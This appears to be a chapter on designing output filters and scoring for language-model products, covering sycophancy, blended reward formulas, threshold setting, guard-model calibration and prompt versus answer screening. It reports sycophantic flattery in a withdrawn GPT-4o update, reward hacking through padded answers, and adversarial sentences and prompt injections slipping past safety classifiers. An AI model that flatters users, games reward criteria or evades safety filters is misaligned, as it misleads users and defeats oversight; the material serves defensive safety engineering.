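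Their other results leave a role for warmth, however. They built a second training set that matched the tests more closely, and wrote the answers either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to each subject. Most of the general decline disappeared. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm version did worse than the adapted one for all three models:

| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone suited to subject |
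|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Warmth and agreement seem at least partly separable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. A warm style probably need not cause errors, but applying it to everything seems to increase the risk.

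### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

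The usual tests before release did not prevent the mistake. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. Training and testing had the same weakness because both relied on whether users liked the answers.

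OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. An operator who tunes an approval step on thumbs-up ratings needs similar precautions, including a measure of correctness that does not depend on what users like.

### Rejecting rudeness without rewarding flattery

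An operator who mainly wants to prevent rudeness can use a politeness check that rejects insults and sneers and approves everything else, instead of selecting the most likeable answer. A plain correction and a flattering agreement are then equally likely to be approved, so the check doesn't change the ratio between them in the model's output, whereas ranking by warmth would favour the flattery.

The tone can also depend on the subject. Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. A politeness scorer could follow the same rule, accepting bluntness in answers to factual questions but rejecting it in conversations about grief.

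A simple politeness check won't filter out the vague answer to the question about the cut, because that answer is polite. The system still needs a preference score to favour a more useful answer. It can apply this score after the checks for harm and correctness, with a small n.

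## Combining the scores into one decision

An approval step with several scorers needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. Some systems use hard filters to reject every candidate that fails a threshold for harm or correctness, then rank the rest by quality. Others put all the scores into one formula and show the candidate with the highest total. They differ most when an answer does badly on a single criterion, because a hard filter rejects it outright, while in a formula high scores on the other criteria can make up for the failure.

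### Filtering, then ranking

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot model of the same name that used a hard filter for safety. The model wrote several candidates and also scored them, which took only a few extra tokens per score because it had already processed the text. The system rejected any candidate whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

**3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)**

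where each P is the estimated probability that human raters would say the answer has that quality. The developers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well in practice. The other two terms count against vague answers, which can easily be sensible. An earlier bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scored 70% on sensibleness.

This formula does not measure truth. LaMDA handled facts in a separate look-up step, in which the model could query a search system, a calculator and a translator and then rewrite its draft. One draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, though most of his career came before her first solo exhibitions. The search results did not support this, so the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her flower arranging. With the look-up step, known sources supported 73.2% of the answers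 that made claims about the world. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in Google's announcement *LaMDA*, point out that such support does not guarantee accuracy.

Here is how the filter and the formula would treat the three answers about the deep cut, with invented scores and a safety threshold of 0.80:

| Answer | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, graphic | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
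| Vague | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| Fluent, false | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.46 |

The filter blocks the correct answer, and the false answer then outscores the vague one by 4.46 to 3.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would not help by itself, because the false answer also outscores the correct one. The operator would also have to add a correctness check.

LaMDA's actual safety rules banned gore only if its main purpose was to shock, so an ideal scorer would not have marked down the correct answer for gore. But the rules also covered medical advice and claims that contradict medical consensus, and a single score covered all of these rules, which *LaMDA* calls a key limitation. An operator who lowers the threshold to allow medical detail also lets through more of the other content the rules forbid. Separate scores for categories such as gore and dangerous advice would avoid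 this.

### When ranking favours the filter's mistakes

Ranking can also make a filter's misses more harmful. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that filter candidates for safety and then show the one a reward model scores highest. Such a system can over-optimise even if its filter rarely misses a harmful answer.

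Suppose that 1% of candidates are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer the generator could write. The chance of drawing at least one of these among n candidates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. Whenever that happens, the user sees a harmful answer. A filter that judges 99% of candidates correctly could therefore fail on almost every question when there are 500 candidates.

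The effect was milder in a test with real models. The researchers took 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and had a small Qwen model write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and another classifier judged whether the winner was harmful. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the answers shown were harmful. With 256 candidates, the share depended on the reward model:

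| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers shown | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only harmful candidates passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful candidate outranked the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The candidates and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Wachi and colleagues also tried a softer selection rule that limits how strongly the system favours high scores. It helped with Beaver, but with Skywork it showed more harmful answers than ordinary ranking (8.7% compared with 6.8%). An operator therefore needs to test the filter and the reward model together, at the value of n that the product will use.

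### One blended score

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022, used a blended score. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. The system wrote eight candidates, four of them based on search results, and showed the one with the highest value of

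**e^r / (e^r + e^m) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)**

Here r is the reward model's score for the candidate, and m is that model's average score on a set of test answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first factor is the share of people who would prefer the candidate to an average answer, so an average answer gets 0.5. Each q is the estimated probability that the candidate follows one of the n rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Without the n-th root, the product would shrink as the developers added rules, even for an answer likely to follow every rule.

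The root also reduces the effect of a single serious failure. If 22 rules score 0.99 and one scores 0.10, the geometric mean is still about 0.90, so an answer that very probably breaks a rule loses only about a tenth of its score. It would beat an average answer that follows every rule if slightly more than 55% of people preferred it. The geometric mean is zero if any rule scores exactly zero, but scorers rarely give exactly zero. In this example, the one bad score would have to be about 0.00000015 to bring the mean down to 0.5.

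The formula has no separate factor for truth. But the reward model learned partly from raters' judgements of whether the evidence supported an answer, so truth could affect the first factor. When Sparrow gave evidence with an answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This rate reflects both training Sparrow to follow the rules and choosing among eight candidates. Violations of some rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice and insults, did not fall.

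### Weights and actual influence

A term's weight in a blended score can be a poor guide to its influence on the result. In the LaMDA example, sensibleness has three times the weight of the other terms but the least influence, because its scores range only from 0.90 to 0.95. It can change the total by at most 0.15, while specificity can change it by 0.60 and interestingness by 0.50.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, give a general version of this point. Let Δ be a criterion's average score among answers that meet it, minus its average among answers that do not. A criterion with weight w then has an effective weight of

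**w · Δ**

so a scorer that separates good from bad answers sharply has more influence than a hesitant one with the same weight.

The researchers tried to correct for differences in Δ by using the true labels to rescale every criterion so that Δ equals 1, but the ranking got worse. With a small Mistral model as the judge, the share of candidate groups ranked entirely in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This happened partly because dividing by a small Δ also magnifies the scorer's random errors. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two candidates gave the best rankings of the methods they compared.

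Scale matters in the same way when a system adds a rule score to a reward model's score. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained a model on the sum of the reward score and ten times the share of rules that each answer satisfied. They multiplied by ten to bring the share closer to the size of the reward scores. With 20 rules, for example, each broken rule would lower the total by half a point, which a more likeable answer's higher reward score could easily offset.

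### Easy points and missed essentials

Much of the work since 2022, including AUTORULE, combines scores to train a generator rather than to choose among finished answers. Training optimizes the combined score more strongly than choosing among a few candidates does, so it shows the weaknesses of the formula clearly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a common formula, the weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to give medical advice, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then measured how much of such a list the answers covered, and how well they met separate criteria, written by physicians, about making the right decision for the patient. A third model graded both:

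| Score used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The sum encouraged this because meeting easy criteria could make up for missing an essential one. Before training, merely naming a relevant item raised an answer's score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered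 about a third of the lost appropriateness.

If the generator writes the same long, padded answers, an approval step that ranks candidates by such a sum would probably favour them. In the deep cut example, it could rank an answer with ten minor tips above one that explains when to call an ambulance.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements fixed, changed only the weights and the way of averaging, and found no consistent improvement. This is compatible with the medical experiment, where new weights did not help either. That experiment got better results by no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points.

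### Blends with a veto

Some recent systems combine a blended score with a hard filter. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. An answer's score is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. It also drops to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages. An approval step could treat harm and correctness as essential and likeability as additional, and reject any answer that scores zero.

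OpenAI used multiplication to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and reward it with

**h · s**

Multiplying the scores rules out only answers with severe violations, which have s = 0 and get no reward however helpful they are. Minor violations only reduce the reward. For example, a helpful answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, while a completely safe but vague one with h = 0.4 gets 0.4.

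OpenAI compared this approach with training a model to either comply or refuse, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model had also learned to offer partial answers and safe alternatives, so the formula alone may not explain the gains.

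*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a system that weighs reward against harm when it chooses an answer, leaving the generator unchanged. In outline, it subtracts a multiple of each candidate's estimated harm from the candidate's reward score. The operator sets the multiple so that average harm stays below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, the system can still choose a very likeable answer with an unusually high harm score. An operator who needs a limit on every answer has to add a hard filter.

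### How rejections add up

Each extra filter rejects more answers and changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are true and 20 are false. A likeability filter passes 50% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, because people find the false ones more appealing. A correctness check then passes 90% of the remaining true answers and 20% of the remaining false ones.

| Filters used | True answers left | False answers left | False share | Candidates rejected |
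|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Likeability | 40 | 14 | 26% | 46% |
| Likeability and correctness | 36 | 2.8 | 7% | 61% |
| Correctness only | 72 | 4 | 5% | 24% |

The likeability filter raises the share of false answers to 26%, and the correctness check then cuts it to 7%, which is lower than before either filter. The correctness check alone would leave a false share of 5% and twice as many true answers. In this example, the operator should use likeability, if at all, only to rank the answers that pass the correctness check.

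A system that rejects 61% of candidates needs to write several for each question. If candidates passed or failed independently, the user would get no answer 14% of the time with four candidates and 2% of the time with eight. Candidates for the same question tend to share faults, so the real figures would be higher.

The table is also based on the assumption that the two filters make independent errors, so the correctness check catches the same proportion of false answers whether or not people like them. This may be too optimistic, because a well-written falsehood can mislead both scorers. The correctness check passes 4 of the 20 false answers. If all 4 are among the 14 that pass the likeability filter, false answers make up 10% of the answers that pass both filters, instead of 7%.

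Language models used as scorers can make the same mistakes, even when there are several of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. An operator who multiplies the error rates of separate checks can therefore badly underestimate how many bad answers pass them all.

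Shared errors have the opposite effect on good answers. If four checks each wrongly block 5% of good answers, together they would block about 19% if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they all blocked the same answers.

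## Setting the threshold

Every hard filter needs a threshold. Many systems use 0.5, which makes sense only if the score is a reliable probability and showing a bad answer does exactly as much harm as withholding a good one. Systems rarely meet either condition.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, C_harm the cost of showing a harmful answer, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Showing the answer then costs p · C_harm on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_block, because a block does damage only if the answer was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

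(1 − p) · C_block < p · C_harm

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

**p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)**

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a harmful answer, relative to a wrong block | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 |
| 9 times | 0.1 |
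| 99 times | 0.01 |
| 999 times | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the filter blocks an answer that has a 98% chance of being harmless. This can be rational. In Elkan's example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Anthropic's deliberate safety margins around some dangerous subjects follow the same reasoning.

The harm from a wrong decision can also differ from one answer to the next. Suppose blocking the correct advice about the deep cut does 50 units of harm, because the user is bleeding, and upsetting someone with medical detail does 5. The threshold for gore should then be 50/55, or 0.91, so a graphic answer that scores 0.7 would pass. Wrongly blocking a joke might do only 1 unit of harm, which would make the threshold 1/6, or 0.17.

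### Calibration

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A scorer is calibrated if 20% of the answers it scores at 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 800 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 85% are right, and another 200 have a confidence of 60% and 60% are right, the error is 8 percentage points.

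Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard classifiers on 12 datasets. The classifiers' average calibration errors ranged from 11% to 29%, mostly because they were overconfident. Those that classified well were not always well calibrated. On prompts disguised to get past filters, one had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%.

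A common repair is temperature scaling. It converts the score to log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back:

**p_calibrated = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))**

The operator chooses T to fit labelled examples. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) did this for six openly available general models, all of them overconfident. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

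Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers or moves a score across 0.5, so it has no effect on a filter with a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds, the effect can be large. With T = 9, a raw score of 0.001 becomes 0.32. If approving a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 0.01, and the filter would approve this answer using the raw score but block it using the corrected score.

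Calibration also depends on the base rate. Half of Hu's test items were harmful, while in most products harmful answers are rare. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the base rate changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the adjustment is

**new odds = old odds · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]**

Suppose that when half of the answers are harmful, an answer with a score of 0.9 has a 90% probability of being harmful. If only one in a thousand answers is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of 0.9%, which is below a threshold of 1%. The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful answers changes, not what harmful or harmless answers look like.

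In practice the content changes too, and training a model for calibration does not solve this. TypeSafe AI trained its commercial model Jev to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested Jev on 47,611 items, most of them prompt injections, which are texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 64.9% of the attacks and gave those it missed an average probability of 16% of being an attack.

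When a filter performs badly, the threshold is often more to blame than the scores. In a small test with 116 prompts, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that Jev scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt about 98% of the time. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only half of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks while flagging few harmless prompts.

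Some thresholds are also too low for a scorer to support. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev's probabilities start at 0.01 and rise in steps of 0.01. An operator who thinks a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a wrong block needs a threshold of 0.001, but Jev's probabilities are too coarse to separate answers at that level.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

An operator without calibrated scores can try several thresholds on labelled answers and keep the one with the lowest cost. Hu gives a formula for the average cost per answer:

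**R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss**

Here π is the share of answers in the real product that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless answers flagged, Miss is the share of harmful answers missed, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The labelled set can therefore have any mix of harmful and harmless answers, as long as π is realistic.

Hu uses the formula to compare models. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% and missed 7.5%. These rates give the following costs:

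| Base rate | Relative cost of a miss | OLMo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Neither model is better in general. The same is true of a strict and a lenient threshold on a single scorer.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev's average probability often differed from the actual base rate on benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. The paper suggests choosing the threshold from ten labelled items. This helped where Jev had flagged too few items at a threshold of 0.5, but it slightly lowered F1 on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

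An operator who cannot put a price on mistakes can limit their rate instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, adapt the kind of guarantee that Mohri and Hashimoto use for factual claims. If a threshold flags k of n labelled harmless answers, the operator picks the strictest threshold for which

**(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε**

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With 999 harmless answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The limit then holds on average, provided that real answers resemble the labelled ones.

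The guarantee covers only false alarms. How much harm the filter catches depends on the scorer. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a scorer trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose that a product generates a million answers and that one in a thousand is harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Here are its results next to those of a filter that flags only 0.05% of harmless answers:

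| | 1% flagged | 0.05% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful answers shown | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 9,990 | 500 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 8.7% | 66% |

More than nine in ten of the first filter's blocks are wrong, despite its apparent accuracy, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict misconduct, calls ignoring this imbalance the base-rate fallacy. The benchmark assumes that 8% of cases are malicious, far more than the one in a thousand here. Even at that higher rate, none of the models tested caught at least 75% of the malicious cases while being right in at least 70% of their alarms.

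A filter can be worth using even when few of its blocks are correct. The first filter makes 10.5 wrong blocks for every correct one, so it is better than no filter if a harmful answer is more than 10.5 times as bad as a wrong block.

A threshold can be too strict even if that average looks acceptable. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold further, so that the filter catches 96% of harmful answers instead of 95% but flags 2% of harmless ones instead of 1%. The filter then blocks 10 more harmful answers and 9,990 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The cost rule applies to these extra answers near the threshold, which are much less likely to be harmful than the average blocked answer.

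### Redwood's violence filter

The AI safety group Redwood Research tested how strict a filter could be before the quality of its output dropped. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continued stories without introducing injuries. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences and wrote a fourth. A small classifier then rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

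The first classifier was trained on 166,210 examples labelled by contractors. The researchers then had people look for injurious sentences that it scored as safe, and trained new versions on the ones they found. People first wrote these sentences by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased them, and finally people used a tool that suggested word changes to lower the score.

To set the threshold, the researchers asked raters to compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. A preference rate of 50% meant no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be fairly confident that the rate was above 48%, then tested each classifier on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 were injurious:

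| Classifier | Threshold | Injurious items missed | Harmless items rejected | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00174 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.00208 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases too | 0.00174 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks too | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The last classifier rejected about 23,900 harmless items and 2,445 injurious ones, so fewer than one in ten rejections were correct. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

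When the filter rejected a sentence, the system drew another, up to 100 times. Because a story can continue in many ways, the replacement was usually about as good, so wrongly rejecting a sentence did little more than use extra computing time. Even in fiction, though, redrawing sometimes failed. No continuation passed the original filter after one opening that included the words "He died in my arms".

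A factual question may have only one right answer. If something in that answer causes the filter to reject it, the filter will probably reject every new candidate with the same content, and the user will get a wrong answer or none. The correct advice about the deep cut has this problem, because any new draft would have to mention the wound. Ziegler and colleagues also caution that their result may not extend to other kinds of writing.

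Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.0018 implies that a miss is (1 − 0.0018)/0.0018, or about 550, times as bad as a wrong block. This ratio follows from the researchers' quality test, not from a choice they made, and it holds only if the scores are calibrated.

The scores probably were not accurate probabilities for the test items. About 10% of the original training examples were injurious, compared with 2.4% of the test items, and the researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times in training. They also counted examples labelled "Unsure" as injurious. If the scores fitted a training set with five copies of every injurious example, Elkan's adjustment would turn a score of 0.0018 into a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and the implied cost ratio would be about 12,000 instead of 550. This estimate is rough, since the training stories also differed from the test stories in content.

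Training the classifier on attacks made new ones harder to find. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to get an attack past the final classifier, up from 13 for the original. The training did not measurably reduce misses on ordinary stories, but each classifier had only two or three misses, too few to reveal a modest improvement.

The researchers had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. They later acknowledged that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. Most of the ordinary misses were ambiguous, such as a remark that a character "didn't look so good" the last time they met. But in about 40 minutes, one researcher got the filter to approve a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.001. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline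 injuries, so the classifier had trained on few blatant ones. A threshold low enough to catch that sentence would have rejected still more of the harmless sentences, and an attacker could have looked for one with an even lower score.

### Sending doubtful cases to a second check

A filter can also have two thresholds, with a second check for scores that fall between them. Lan and colleagues give illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If the reviewer never made mistakes, review would be the cheapest choice whenever

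0.5 < 100p and 0.5 < 1 − p

that is, for any p between 0.005 and 0.5. Below that range the system should approve the item, and above it block.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, with a threshold so strict that it flagged 98.6% of harmless items in a preliminary test. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send the reviewer more than 91% of all items, and it then blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones.

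*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the November 2026 study that sorted prompts into four outcomes, compares using one threshold with using two. Jev screened prompts for a small Qwen model. In the two-threshold version, Jev also reviewed the model's answers to prompts with intermediate scores. The test used 720 harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest. It also used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?"

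| Design | Prompt thresholds | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| One threshold | 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| One threshold | 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| One threshold | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Two, original setting | 0.30 and 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Two, retuned | 0.60 and 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
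| Two, retuned | 0.45 and 0.55 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

A single threshold of 0.765 refused as few harmless prompts as the original two-threshold design and let through fewer harmful ones, without any review. The review looks valuable only when the two-threshold design is compared with a single threshold of 0.50, which refused far more harmless prompts. Comparing the designs fairly therefore requires tuning both to the same refusal budget. With a budget of 4%, the retuned two-threshold design answered 3.9% of harmful prompts and the single threshold 4.6%, a difference of about five prompts. With a budget of 10%, the difference was about two prompts.

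The choice of test prompts affected the results more than the second check did. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so nearly all stayed blocked over a wide range of thresholds. The harmful XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 increased the share answered from 7.5% to 14.5%. With AdvBench alone, the threshold would have appeared to make little difference.

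The effect of a higher threshold also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.765 let through 16 more harmful prompts and 17 more harmless ones, but almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would let through about 3,000 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one. Ordinary prompts rarely sound as dangerous as those from XSTest, so the real gain would probably be much smaller.

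The model also did not always give harmful help when it "answered". One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe.

The researchers had chosen the retuned thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison, so they also set thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%. They set a limit of 10% on refusals of harmless prompts. The best two-threshold setting used no review. In the test, both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, well over the limit.

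## Deciding where the filter sits and what replaces a rejected answer

A threshold determines what a filter rejects. The operator also has to decide whether the filter checks prompts, answers or both, and what users get when it rejects something.

### Screening prompts, answers or both

When a prompt filter blocks a request, the generator doesn't have to run, but the filter can only predict what the generator would have written. An answer filter checks the actual text, but the check takes time. Using both makes the system more likely to catch harmful content, but also more likely to block a good answer.

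Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared these options for Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire. They judged each design by what the user finally got, using two measures:

**Usefulness = harmless, relevant answers shown / all conversations**

**Harmful Exposure = harmful answers shown / all conversations**

A refusal counts as relevant if it refers to what the user asked for. A stock "I can't assist with that request" does not count, and neither does a block.

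The main test used 1,250 English conversations, each with one prompt and one answer. Annotators wrote the prompts, about half of them harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered with no filter in place. People labelled every prompt and answer, and Microsoft's commercial content filter did the screening.

The second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote the answers, a small public classifier screened them, and language models did the grading.

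| Filter | Usefulness, main test | Exposure, main test | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 3.68% | 95.8% | 1.33% |
| Prompts only | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Answers only | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |

Screening prompts lowered Usefulness so much because the generators handled most harmful prompts safely. In the main test, 618 prompts but only 46 answers were harmful. The prompt filter blocked 622 conversations, only 30 of which would have ended in a harmful answer.

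The answer filter wasn't accurate either. It blocked 120 answers, but only 16 were harmful, and the other 104 were harmless and relevant. It missed the remaining 30 harmful answers. One reason may be that Hu and colleagues used the same filter in both places, though it suits short, prompt-like text. A filter built for answers might do better.

They recommend setting a maximum Harmful Exposure and choosing the most useful design that meets it. In the main test, a limit of 2.5% would favour screening only the answers, and a limit of 1% would require both filters. None of the filters would meet a limit of 0.5%.

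An operator who can compare the two kinds of harm can use the cost rule instead. Compared with no filter, an answer filter loses 104 useful answers and stops 16 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than 6.5 times as bad as a lost useful one. Adding prompt screening to the answer filter loses another 498 useful answers and stops another 18 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 28 times as bad. Screening prompts alone is never the best choice on these figures.

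The main test contained far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does. Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 prompts from two days of real traffic. Switching from both filters to the answer filter alone reduced blocks from about 224 to 172 and let through about two more harmful answers. Automatic graders judged which answers were harmful, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations.

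The designs may rank differently in other languages, in longer conversations or with a generator that refuses less often. An operator whose generator has little safety training has more reason to screen prompts.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers have made a similar change in how they train generators. OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse based on the request. With safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, it judges the answer instead.

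Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about what battery and wiring would reliably set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The question is dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve innocent or harmful purposes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the same request was worded differently. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when given the engineering version, but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

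The generator learns in training to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The test in the policy on illegal acts is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse even general information to someone who states an intent to do harm.

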